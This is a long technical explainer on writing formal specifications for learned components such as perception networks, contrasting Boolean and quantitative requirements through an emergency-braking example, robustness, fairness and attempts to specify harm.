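# Formal specification of learned components: Boolean and quantitative requirements

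## What is a formal specification, and when is it Boolean or quantitative?

A formal specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must and must not do. It belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to specify, design and check systems. The specification for a sorting program is short. The output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. A specification for a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images is much harder to write, because nobody has a definition of a pedestrian in pixels. Such a network is a learned component, meaning that engineers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing it by hand. People who train networks also state their aims as scores to raise or lower, while formal methods have traditionally used statements that are either true or false.

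### The verification question

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes verification as starting from three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ, which is the specification. The verifier checks whether S satisfies Φ when running in E. If it doesn't, the verifier typically returns a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which Φ fails. Some tools also supply a proof when S satisfies Φ.

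Whether a system meets its specification also depends on the environment model E. A brake that passes on an empty test track may fail in a street where children play. The traditional approach lets the environment do anything within stated limits, so E contains more behaviours than can really occur. This works well for a device driver, since a property that holds for all the behaviours in E also holds for the real ones. But in city traffic, if the other cars in the model may do anything a car can physically do, one of them can always cause a crash. Seshia and colleagues expected such models to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would become useless in practice. They also doubted that anyone could list all the environment variables that matter.

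### An emergency brake as the running example

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) introduced an example that much of this literature shares, an automatic emergency braking system, in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*. A neural network classifies images from a camera at the front of a car and passes the results to a controller. The controller also receives the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle, and it controls the brakes and accelerator. As the car moves, the camera takes a new image and the loop repeats. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) analyses a variant in which the controller chooses between no braking, light braking and full braking, and does not brake when the network fails to detect the obstacle.

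The requirement in words: whenever the car is moving, its distance to any object must exceed a safe minimum. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write it in signal temporal logic (STL), a logic for statements about real-valued signals over time. In slightly simplified notation the formula is:

G [ car moving ⇒ dist(car, object) > Δ ]

G stands for "always", the arrow for "if … then", and Δ for the minimum distance, which is 5 metres in the original example. Because of the arrow, the condition holds automatically when the car is stationary, even if a pedestrian comes closer than Δ. A car that never moves therefore satisfies the formula, so reaching a destination has to be a second requirement. The formula does not include pixels or the network because it is a requirement on the whole system. A later section examines the drawbacks of this choice.

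A trace is the record of one run. Dreossi and colleagues define it as a sequence of times, each with the system's state and input at that moment. For the brake, the state might be distance and speed. The system satisfies the formula if every trace does. Verification, in the strict sense, proves that every trace in the model satisfies the formula. Falsification looks for a counterexample, which is a trace that violates it.

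Dreossi and colleagues chose falsification because they saw no prospect of proving models correct when they have strongly non-linear dynamics and parts whose inner workings are unknown. The number of possible inputs alone is discouraging, since a colour camera with 1000 × 600 pixels can produce 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different images, a number with more than four million digits. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) likewise judged that testing from the outside is often the only feasible option for large systems.

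Researchers have since moved towards proof on small versions of the same brake. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests its verification tool on a car that starts at a distance of up to 60 from an obstacle, with a speed of up to 30, and must stop before the distance reaches zero. Because a proof needs a mathematical description of what the camera would show, a generative network replaces the camera. It produces an image from the distance and four small random numbers, which are redrawn at every step to vary the picture. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses a learned model as the environment of an emergency brake. Such a proof covers only the images the generator can produce. Whether real streets look like those images is a question about E rather than Φ.

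### Truth values and numbers

A Boolean specification maps each trace to true or false, so it is equivalent to the set of permitted traces. A quantitative specification maps each trace to a number. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general definition, in which the values can come from any suitably ordered set.

Their example is a system that receives requests and grants them. "Every request is eventually granted" is a Boolean property, while the longest wait and the average wait between a request and its grant are quantitative. The Boolean verdict need not be a coarse summary of these numbers. If the first request waits one tick of the clock, the second two, the third three, and so on forever, every request is eventually granted, but the average wait grows without limit.

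Boolean specifications include safety and liveness properties, which differ in how they can be refuted. The braking rule is a safety property because any violation can be seen after finitely many steps, at the first moment when the moving car is too close. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, and no finite recording can refute it, because the car might still arrive later. Corso and colleagues note that a concrete counterexample is enough to show that a safety property fails, whereas showing that a liveness property fails takes a formal argument.

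Whether a specification is Boolean or quantitative depends on the kind of answer it returns, not on whether it contains numbers. The braking rule mentions 5 metres but is Boolean. So is "the probability of a collision on a trip is below one in a million", because a given system either satisfies or violates it. *From boolean to quantitative notions of correctness* (Henzinger, 2010) makes this point about the logics for timed and random systems, which remained essentially Boolean although they deal in quantities. Fixing a threshold turns any quantitative specification into a Boolean one and loses the finer grading.

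A number can also describe either a single behaviour or a whole system. Henzinger first gives a value to each behaviour and then combines these into a value for the system, for instance by taking the worst case or the average. The two steps are independent, so a system's response time can be the worst of all average response times or the average of all worst ones. Two teams that both report "the response time" of a system may therefore have measured different quantities.

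### Margin, probability and cost

Three sorts of number appear in work on learned components, and people often mix them up.

A margin measures by how much one trace satisfies or violates a requirement, and its sign gives the Boolean verdict. For the brake, the margin is the smallest distance to an object while the car was moving, minus Δ. If Δ is 5 metres, a smallest distance of 6.2 metres gives a margin of 1.2 metres, and a smallest distance of 4.8 metres gives −0.2 metres. Computing a margin requires no assumption about how often anything happens. The temporal logic literature has a general method for computing such a number, called the satisfaction degree, from any STL formula.

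A probability measures how often a system satisfies the requirement, and computing it requires a distribution over situations or errors. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, compute one for a car approaching a pavement that has a pedestrian, some other object or nothing on it. The car must stop just before the pavement if a pedestrian is on it, and must not stop there otherwise. They start from the network's confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true class, the share of test images that the network labels as each class. They treat these shares as the probabilities that the controller receives each label at a given step, use them to build a Markov chain (a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities), and use existing software to compute the probability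 that the car satisfies the requirement.

Badithela and colleagues show that raising recall, the share of real pedestrians that the network finds, is not always the best way to satisfy the formal requirements, although designers of safety-critical systems usually try to raise it. The reason is that a false alarm makes the car stop where the rules forbid it. Their calculation multiplies the probabilities from step to step, which treats errors on successive images as independent. But a network that misses a pedestrian in dark clothes will probably miss the same pedestrian a moment later, so the true probability of failure may be higher than the computed one.

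A cost, or with the opposite sign a reward, expresses what a designer wants to minimise or maximise, and it can add up quite different things. For the brake it might charge one point for every second of delay and a thousand points for every violation of the distance rule. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the reward is the number that the agent receives as it acts, and training aims at a high total. In ordinary supervised training the corresponding quantity is the loss, which measures the error on labelled examples:

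L(w) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ)) + λR(w)

Here w stands for the weights of the network, ℓ for its error on one image xᵢ with the correct label yᵢ, and m for the number of examples. R penalises complicated networks, and λ sets how heavily. The loss of the brake's network averages over individual images and does not measure what happens over a whole trip. It can be small even if the network fails on the few images that determine whether the car stops in time.

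The three can rank the same systems differently. Suppose engineers simulate a thousand trips with each of two brake designs, with Δ set to 5 metres. Design A is conservative and slow, and it hits an obstacle once. Design B is quicker and never hits anything, but it comes within 4.8 metres of an obstacle on twenty trips.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean verdict over all trips | false | false |
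| Worst margin | −5 m | −0.2 m |
| Share of trips with a violation | 0.1% | 2% |
| Average delay per trip | 8 s | 3 s |
| Average cost at 1,000 points per violation | 9 | 23 |
| Average cost at 100 points per violation | 8.1 | 5 |

Design B has the better worst-case margin, but design A violates the rule less often. Under a cost function, the ranking depends on the penalty for a violation and reverses at about 263 points. The braking rule doesn't set that penalty. Most people would choose B, which hits nobody, only after looking at the margin, because the frequency of violations doesn't show that A has a collision.

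The vocabulary in the literature makes the confusion worse. Corso and colleagues use "cost function" for whatever guides the search for failures, and for temporal logic formulas the natural choice is the margin. To find failures that are also likely, they describe minimising a cost that combines the two quantities, c − λp, where c can be the margin of a run, p is the probability density of the disturbances that produced it, and λ is a weight that the user picks.

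### What each form is good for

The main argument for Boolean specifications is that they compose. Joining any two with "and" gives another Boolean specification, whereas adding metres of clearance to seconds of delay requires deciding how many metres are worth one second. Another advantage is that if an abstract design satisfies a Boolean requirement, so does any detailed program that faithfully implements the design.

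Henzinger (2013), in *Quantitative reactive modeling and verification*, proposes a numerical counterpart, in which d measures how far one thing falls short of another:

d(S, r) ≤ d(S, S′) + d(S′, r)

The distance from the program S to the requirement r is at most the distance from S to the design S′ plus the distance from S′ to r. This bound is useful, but shortfalls can accumulate along a chain of designs. In the Boolean case, if the first design satisfies r and each later step correctly implements the one before it, the program satisfies r too. Henzinger, who argues for quantitative specifications, concedes that quantitative readings of requirements often lack compositionality. But the Boolean advantage is available only where each part has a specification, and the network in the brake has none.

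One reason to use a quantitative specification is that it can rank programs that a Boolean one cannot distinguish. Two programs may both satisfy a requirement even though one handles faulty inputs better, or both violate it even though one misbehaves less often or less severely. Few large programs are entirely correct, so many practical comparisons are between programs that both violate the requirement.

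Numbers also make it possible to optimise. Suppose a search for a counterexample to the braking rule records only "satisfied" for each simulated trip. These results give no guidance on which trip to try next, and if failures are rare, a random search may never find one. With a margin, the search can tell that a trip that ended 0.3 metres from a violation is a better place to continue than one that ended 30 metres away. Numbers are useful in training for the same reason. Training improves a network by small steps that lower the loss, and a function with only two values has no slope to follow.

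### The "Verified AI" papers

The problem in its present form goes back to Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry at the University of California, Berkeley. Their July 2016 paper defined "Verified AI" as the goal of designing AI systems that provably meet mathematically specified requirements, and named five challenges, including specification. As an example, they asked how one could specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. They thought that writing a specification might even be impossible where the task involves a version of the Turing test, with human performance as the standard. The paper discussed quantitative requirements separately, under the heading of scaling verification to larger systems. A revision in October 2017 pointed to the mismatch between Boolean specifications and the cost and reward functions of machine learning. In July 2022, *Communications of the ACM* published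 a further version, *Toward Verified AI*, which distinguishes three difficulties of specification.

Some tasks are hard to formalise, whether or not a neural network performs them. A correctness condition for the brake's network, for example, would need a formal definition of every type of road user. The form of the specification is a separate difficulty. A designer may have several objectives, some of which must hold together while others must give way to each other in certain surroundings, and true-or-false formulas and objective functions handle this differently. A third difficulty is the gap between data and formal requirements. Labelled examples are often the only statement of a trained network's correct behaviour, but they cover finitely many inputs and may contain bias or labelling mistakes, whereas a formal specification covers every possible input.

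Researchers are still working on these difficulties four years later. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report severe problems of scale and specification when engineers apply formal verification directly to large models. For the boundary between a network and the rest of a system, they recommend descriptions that allow for probabilities and sets of possible values, instead of the purely Boolean properties of older practice. Under their proposal, a perception component that outputs the label "pedestrian" should also give the evidence for the label, an estimate of its uncertainty, and the conditions under which the prediction remains reliable.

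## Why is it hard to state what a perception or language component must do?

In the classical sense of formal methods, the brake's network is correct if it gives the right label to every possible image. This takes one line to write:

for every image x: f(x) = "pedestrian" if and only if P(x)

Here f is the network and P is the property that an image shows a pedestrian. The requirement depends on P, but P has no definition in terms of pixels, so there is nothing definite to prove.

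Sorting is easier to specify completely than perception or language. The output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. These two requirements determine whether an output is correct for any list.

### Learned and unspecified are different things

Replacing the network with hand-written rules would not help, because someone would still have to compare the rules with P. *No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023) describes systems that show the two questions are separate. ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, has a mathematical definition of what it must do, so the open question is whether a learned version meets that definition. Conversely, expert systems built from explicit rules often lack a specification of what the rules should achieve together.

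In conventional safety-critical software, an engineer can justify any value in the program by pointing to the requirement that led to it. Terrier notes that this is generally impossible for the values a neural network learns.

Learned components are also used mostly for tasks that lack specifications. Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, expect ordinary programming to remain cheaper for tasks that are easy to specify, such as interfacing with a database. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, go further and call the inability to specify clear requirements the reason to use machine learning. An engineer who could define a pedestrian in pixels could usually write that definition as a program, without training data.

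We can take an exact P from a simulator, which Terrier mentions as a possible formal specification. The simulator draws each image from a description that records whether the scene contains a pedestrian. P(x) then means that the simulator produced x from a scene with a pedestrian. This definition is precise, but it doesn't apply to a photograph of a real street.

### Why nobody has written the definition

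People recognise pedestrians without following a rule they could write down. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Two people can agree on the label of every image they are shown and still be unable to state the definition they are both applying.

The number of possible images is another difficulty. A rule can cover infinitely many inputs, as the two-line specification for lists does. Without a rule, the alternative is a table with the right answer for each image. For the brake's camera, that table would be impossibly long, and a labelled dataset fills in only a tiny part of it.

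A deeper problem is that an image may not determine whether P holds. A life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus can produce the same pixels as a person standing in front of the bus, so no rule based on a single image can be right in both cases. Strictly, then, P has to be defined as a property of the street the camera was pointing at, not of the image.

Whether a language component's output is correct depends even more on facts outside its input. The answer "take two tablets" may be good advice for one patient but dangerous for another who already takes a similar medicine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) distinguishes requirements that relate inputs to outputs from requirements that relate inputs to outcomes in the world. A program can check an input–output rule such as "never output a dose above the printed maximum" by examining the text. "Never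 give advice that makes the patient worse" concerns outcomes, so checking it requires a model of what happens after the patient reads the answer.

### How long would a full specification be?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that some tasks are too complex to specify, including content recommendation, email drafting and translation. They define a formal specification as a program that takes any other program and returns whether that program meets the specification. They measure a task's complexity by the length of the shortest such program, known as Kolmogorov complexity. They report a conjecture that this length exceeds a million lines of code for many tasks.

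Taken literally, the definition would imply that sorting also has no specification, because by Rice's theorem no program can decide for every other program whether it sorts correctly. Yet sorting can be specified in two lines. The natural fix is to ask instead for a program that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable, and for sorting this program is short.

For pedestrian detection, the judge and the detector are almost the same program. A judge becomes a detector if we give it the label "pedestrian" and check whether it accepts, and a correct detector becomes a judge if we compare its label with the proposed one. For this task, the conjecture therefore means that no program of under a million lines recognises pedestrians correctly. For translation, the specification may be longer than the program, because it has to accept every good translation while the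 program needs to produce only one.

The claim is plausible, since nobody has found a short program for these tasks, but the evidence for it is weak. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which is 144 pages long yet incomplete and far from formal, and the very long documents that define web standards. At 50 lines a page, the Act has about 7,000 lines, less than one per cent of a million, and it regulates many kinds of system instead of defining one task. The claim may also be impossible to prove, because Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that no particular object can be proved from a fixed set of axioms to be more complex than a limit that depends on those axioms.

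If the conjecture is true, a specification would be too long for anyone to read and judge whether it expresses what they want. It would then lose its main advantage over the program, which is that people can check it more easily. Length alone would not make it impossible to write, since programmers maintain software with many millions of lines.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses the same measure to derive a different limit, a bound on what any sound verification system can prove. The bound comes from the mismatch between what the system can describe and the information in the individual case, and more computing power does not remove it. It restricts proofs but leaves open whether anyone can write the specification. Any fixed proof system also fails to certify some correct sorting programs, even though sorting is easy to specify.

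### When people want different things

The other limit that El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe is disagreement. People differ about which posts a platform should remove, what an unbiased image generator should draw, and how a text should be completed. Often nobody knows how many people hold each view, and individuals may be unsure of their own. More precise language does not help, because two people can write exact rules for removing posts that contradict each other. This is less of a problem for the brake. People may disagree about whether someone on a scooter is a pedestrian, but few would deny that the car should avoid hitting them.

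As a remedy, El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose specifying who decides, and how. Societies have never agreed on a formula for the right punishment for a crime, and have instead written constitutions that set out how to make and change the law. Their software example is WeBuildAI, a 2019 system for choosing which organisations receive donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and the non-profit that runs the scheme all have voting power. Each participant can either let the system learn a model of their preferences or write one themselves.

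Such a voting procedure can have a formal specification even when the outcome has none. A verifier could prove that the software counts every vote with the agreed weight, but not that the food went to the right place. People must also choose the voters and weights beforehand, and they may disagree about those too.

### People as the standard

The most developed attempt to define correct perception without defining the objects uses human performance as the reference. Hu and colleagues start from the rule that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either. To make the rule checkable, they had to measure the change and find out how much of it people tolerate.

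Hu and colleagues measure visual change in an image using Visual Information Fidelity, an existing formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. They define the visual change as one minus this value, or as zero if the change is invisible or improves the picture. The settings of an image filter are a poor measure because the same increase in brightness can improve a dark picture and degrade a bright one.

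About 2,000 people recruited online then looked at images for 200 milliseconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". The images had undergone one of eight transformations, including frost, blur and added noise, and five people judged each one. For every transformation, the researchers looked for the amount of visual change at which human performance drops significantly. For frost, accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.84. These thresholds go into two requirements, here in simplified notation:

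- accuracy on images with change up to t_c ≥ accuracy on the original images
- agreement on images with change up to t_p ≥ agreement on barely changed images

Agreement is the share of images that the network labels the same way before and after the transformation. Engineers can check the agreement requirement even when no correct labels are available.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 trained networks, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. The shortfalls could be small. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, was right on 99.53 per cent of the original images and on 99.08 per cent of those with added noise.

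Both requirements compare a network's behavior on changed images with its behavior on the originals, so neither defines what counts as a car. In the paper's worked example, ResNet-50 satisfies the accuracy requirement even though it correctly labels only one in three original images and one in three brightened images. A network that always answers "not car" would satisfy the agreement requirement, and it would also satisfy the accuracy requirement if the changed images contained the same share of cars as the originals. The requirements are therefore only a partial specification. Anyone who uses them must also require accuracy on the original images, which brings back the need for correct labels.

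The formulas also constrain averages, whereas the paper's title suggests a requirement on each image. A network can miss a car that every participant recognised and still pass if it does well enough on the other images. What people can see also depends on how long they look. The 200-millisecond limit was meant to make the comparison between people and machines fair, but a driver who watches the road for two seconds may be able to see through far more frost.

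The thresholds hold only for the task and the kind of images in the experiment, so a version for pedestrians would need its own experiment. For JPEG compression, people tolerated a visual change of 0.94 on images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but only 0.60 on the much smaller images in CIFAR-10. Results within ImageNet were stable, as the curves from random subsets of 60 per cent of the images did not differ significantly from the full results.

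A larger successor study replaced the pass mark with a score. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, collected judgements from 7,718 participants on 14 kinds of image corruption, with 16 categories to choose from. They plotted accuracy against visual change over the whole range from 0 to 1, for people and for 21 networks. The score is

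1 − (area by which the human curve lies above the network's) / (area under the human curve)

and a network scores 1 if it is at least as accurate as people at every level of change. No network reached this, and the gap was largest for blur. These networks date from early 2024 or before, so newer ones may do better.

With one kind of noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people once the visual change passed 0.85. This shows a limit of the human standard, which requires little of a network when people can no longer recognise anything. A braking system that works in thick fog would be better than one that fails where drivers fail. The measure of change also covers only pixel-level corruption, so it does not cover a pedestrian who is lying on the road or half hidden by a van.

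For language components, the counterpart of a harmless change to an image would be a rewording that keeps the meaning. But there is no formal definition of when two sentences mean the same thing.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Specifications for systems that give advice or act on their own often need a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of safety-critical AI should supply a quantitative guarantee of safety, and they call systems with such a guarantee "guaranteed safe AI". The guarantee rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which correspond to the environment model, the property and the checking tool in ordinary verification. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of an AI system's policy and a world model. The scale has an upper bound so that a system can satisfy the specification completely, which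 relieves the pressure to optimise further.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case for written specifications with the weakness of testing. ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Finding no serious failure in testing doesn't show that none exists, especially when other people are trying to cause one. Dalrymple and colleagues also see a political advantage in written specifications, because regulators and the public can inspect and contest the assumptions.

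Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would require a very detailed model of the world to determine the consequences of each answer. One could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. Harm is also vague, since people sometimes dispute whether anyone was harmed. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well in normal use but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it (Goodhart's law).

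An appendix to the paper nevertheless offers a definition. It uses a causal model, which is a set of equations that state how each variable depends on others and what would change if someone intervened. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if two conditions hold:

- the utility of the actual outcome is below the default
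- some alternative event would have led to a better outcome

Suppose a chatbot recommends a treatment that removes half of a patient's pain, when another treatment would have removed all of it. The utilities are 0.4 without treatment, 0.7 for the actual outcome and 1 for the better treatment. If the default is no treatment, the advice did no harm, because 0.7 is above 0.4. If the default is good medical care, with a utility of 0.9, the same advice was harmful. This definition of harm is exact, but the verdict depends on a default that someone has to choose, and people tend to disagree about such choices. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and say that implementing it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

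Doubts about provable safety predate this proposal. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports substantial scepticism among workshop participants about formally verifying AI, and observes that properties which are hard to specify in advance are also hard to verify. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects further objections. One is that nobody can verify the safety of a system whose behaviour is truly unexpected. This is too strong, because a proof can limit behaviour without predicting it. For example, a programmer can prove that a chess program never makes an illegal move without knowing which move it will choose. Another objection is that "provable safety" is never a 100 per cent guarantee, because the formal reasoning may contain errors.

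Dalrymple and colleagues answer several objections, including that the world is too complex to model. They reply that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system really meets the specification. The guarantee can become weak over many steps. With an ε of 0.1 per cent and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37 per cent.

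Their main reply on specification is that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should aim for, so the difficulty is not special to theirs. This is fair, but a developer who trains a system on an imperfect score can treat the result as provisional and keep testing, whereas a proof is meant to give high assurance, which a mistake in the specification would undermine. They also expect better AI to help, such as by criticising a proposed specification or finding cases where two candidates give different results.

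The paper's strongest examples avoid the general concept of harm. They are machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, an engineer can write the requirement today. A more ambitious version elsewhere in the paper would require the system to reject any sequence that could be used to produce substances harmful to human health. To specify that, an engineer would need a model of how molecules cause disease and a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

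## What can be required of a learned component on its own?

Engineers can write conditions that every good pedestrian detector must meet, even without defining a pedestrian. A network that violates any of these conditions is faulty, but they are only partial specifications, because a network can satisfy them all and still be wrong about pedestrians. In 2018, Seshia and colleagues collected the conditions that researchers were already using, often without calling them specifications. They sorted the conditions by meaning and by the number of network runs needed to expose a violation.

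### Conditions on inputs and outputs

The simplest kind joins a condition P on the input to a condition Q on the result:

for every input x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x))

The standard example is ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its learned version consists of 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. A network receives five numbers that describe the two aircraft, such as their distance and speeds, and returns a score for each of five advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One of the ten properties in common use requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, but it leaves open which way the pilot should turn. Here P is a range for each input and Q compares the outputs, so both are easy to write.

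Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which gives 186 checks of a property on a network. When researchers first attempted these checks, some took days and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools completed all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per check. The tools proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the property, in the other 47.

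For an image network, P is harder to write because the inputs are pixels. Some useful conditions refer only to the outputs, so nobody has to define an object in terms of pixels. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) gives one for a network that classifies pictures of clothing. If the network labels a picture "coat", the score for "pullover" must not be lower than the score for "sneaker".

Early verification tools made even such short conditions awkward to state. The ACAS Xu properties were originally written into the verifier's code, and another tool required users to program each new constraint and recompile. Shriver and colleagues built a common language and a translator for 13 verifiers, which raised the tools' support for existing benchmarks from 30 to 74 per cent. The translator can also add layers that classify a network's outputs as violations or non-violations, so that a tool that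 handles only perturbation robustness can check the coat rule.

### Perturbation robustness around one image

Local perturbation robustness concerns a single chosen input x:

for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ β: f(x + δ) = f(x)

The size ‖δ‖ is often the largest change to any one colour value. One competition benchmark of small photographs sets β to 1/255. Brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so every colour value may move by up to one step, a change people can't see.

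*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes a counterexample by three constraints. The changed image must be admissible, be close enough to the original, and make the network behave as an attacker wants, for instance by returning a different label. The same constraints lead to two optimisation problems, finding the smallest change that alters the label and finding the permitted change that raises the loss most. The size of the smallest change measures how far the original image is from a counterexample, which adds a margin to the Boolean verdict.

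This formula compares the network with itself, as do the requirements that Hu and colleagues based on human performance, so a detector can satisfy it by missing the same pedestrian in x and in every nearby image. Many benchmarks therefore replace f(x) with the correct label, which someone has to supply. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label throughout the neighbourhood. Ladner and colleagues list a network that labels 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent for changes up to 2/255. For a network of the same design trained for changes up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. These proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of the test images, and almost every image a car's camera takes lies outside them.

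### Why the strict global version always fails

The obvious extension is to require the same for all inputs:

for all x₁, x₂: ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ β ⇒ f(x₁) = f(x₂)

Only a classifier that gives every input the same label satisfies this requirement, so even a perfect pedestrian detector violates it. If β is 1/255 and the network labels one image "pedestrian" and another "no pedestrian", the first image can be turned into the second in at most 255 steps, each moving every colour value at most 1/255 closer to its value in the second image. At least one step must change the label, and the images before and after that step are a counterexample. The same argument works for any positive β and any connected input space, because a chain of small steps joins any two inputs.

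One repair is to apply the requirement only to real photographs. The requirement could then hold if every real photograph with a pedestrian differed by more than β from every real photograph without one, because the chain would have to include images that no camera takes. But someone would have to define the set of real photographs, and a pedestrian slowly disappearing into fog may produce a chain of real photographs.

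A network can also have a third answer, "unsure". The requirement is then that two close inputs never receive different definite labels. The chain can now pass from "pedestrian" through "unsure" to "no pedestrian" if the unsure region is wide enough. A network that always answers "unsure" also meets this requirement, so engineers must also limit how often it may give that answer.

Seshia and colleagues give a version that requires similar outputs instead of equal ones. This escapes the argument because similarity does not carry over along a chain. A pedestrian score can fall from 1 to 0 over 255 steps without ever changing by more than 0.01 in one step. A common form of this limits the slope:

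|s(x₁) − s(x₂)| ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

where s is the score and L a constant. The jump returns as soon as a controller brakes whenever the score exceeds 0.5, so this repair moves the problem from the network to the threshold.

Finally, one can turn the Boolean requirement into a quantitative one by measuring how often the property fails instead of requiring it everywhere. The 2018 taxonomy includes "adversarial frequency", the share of inputs at which local perturbation robustness does not hold.

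### Invariance, monotonicity and fairness

Semantic invariance requires the output to stay the same under changes that should not matter, rather than under small pixel changes. To specify it, designers group the inputs into classes and require the same output within each class. For a car detector, a class might contain all images that differ only in the position or size of the car. The designer has to limit these transformations, because repeated shrinking turns a car into a single pixel and repeated shifting moves it out of the picture.

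A benchmark called safeNLP applies the idea to sentences. It uses rewordings of each sentence, made by changing characters and words and by asking a language model for paraphrases. Each version is converted into a list of 30 numbers, and a small classifier must give the desired label to every point in the smallest box that contains all the lists for one sentence. One of the two datasets contains questions users ask to find out whether they are talking to a machine. In 2026 the best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 requirements and found counterexamples for the other 662. But a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording that nobody generated may lie outside the box.

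Monotonicity applies when the inputs have a natural order:

for all x₁, x₂: x₁ ⪯ x₂ ⇒ f(x₁) ⪯ f(x₂)

Suppose a network decides on loans, and applicant A earns more than applicant B but is otherwise identical. If B gets the loan, A should get it too. This requirement is called monotonicity. One competition benchmark includes a local version for aircraft maintenance, where networks estimate how long a mechanical part will last and the properties concern shifts of 5 to 20 per cent from a given sensor reading.

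Individual fairness requires similar decisions for similar people. A strict version compares two loan applications that differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, and requires the same decision. A counterfactual version uses a causal model to work out what else about the applicant would be different if the attribute were, and requires the same decision in that imagined world. Group fairness compares rates instead. Demographic parity, for example, requires that

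P(approved | group 1) = P(approved | group 2)

A component can satisfy one of these requirements and violate the other. A bank that decides on income alone gives the same decision to two applications that differ only in sex, but it violates demographic parity if more men than women exceed its income threshold. A bank that approves 30 of 100 applicants in each group satisfies parity even if it picks the most creditworthy applicants in one group and chooses at random in the other.

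Global perturbation robustness and individual fairness have exactly the same form, which they share with semantic invariance and monotonicity:

for all x₁, x₂: R(x₁, x₂) ⇒ S(f(x₁), f(x₂))

| Requirement | R: which pairs to compare | S: how the outputs must relate |
|---|---|---|
| Global perturbation robustness | pixels differ by at most β | same label |
| Semantic invariance | same content after a permitted transformation | same label |
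| Monotonicity | x₂ ranks at least as high as x₁ | output for x₂ is at least as high |
| Individual fairness | similar applicants | similar decisions |

Because the four requirements have the same form, they share weaknesses. A network with a constant output satisfies all four, so a lender who rejects everyone is monotonic and individually fair. The chain argument also applies to fairness. If applicants whose incomes differ by at most £100 must receive the same decision, then 900 steps connect an income of £10,000 to one of £100,000, and the lender must approve both applicants or neither. The rule about protected attributes avoids this problem because it applies only to pairs of applicants with the same income.

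Robustness and individual fairness differ in the choice of R. A program can compute the distance between two images, and most people will accept that a one-step change in brightness should not matter. Which applicants count as similar is a moral and legal question, and much of the disagreement about fairness concerns this question. Group fairness does not fit the form. Demographic parity, for example, is a requirement about rates in a population, so no pair of applications can violate it.

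### One run or several

A single run is enough to show that a network violates an input–output condition. For example, an ACAS Xu network violates one if it outputs "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is approaching from straight ahead. Such conditions are trace properties, since each trace, taken on its own, is either permitted or not.

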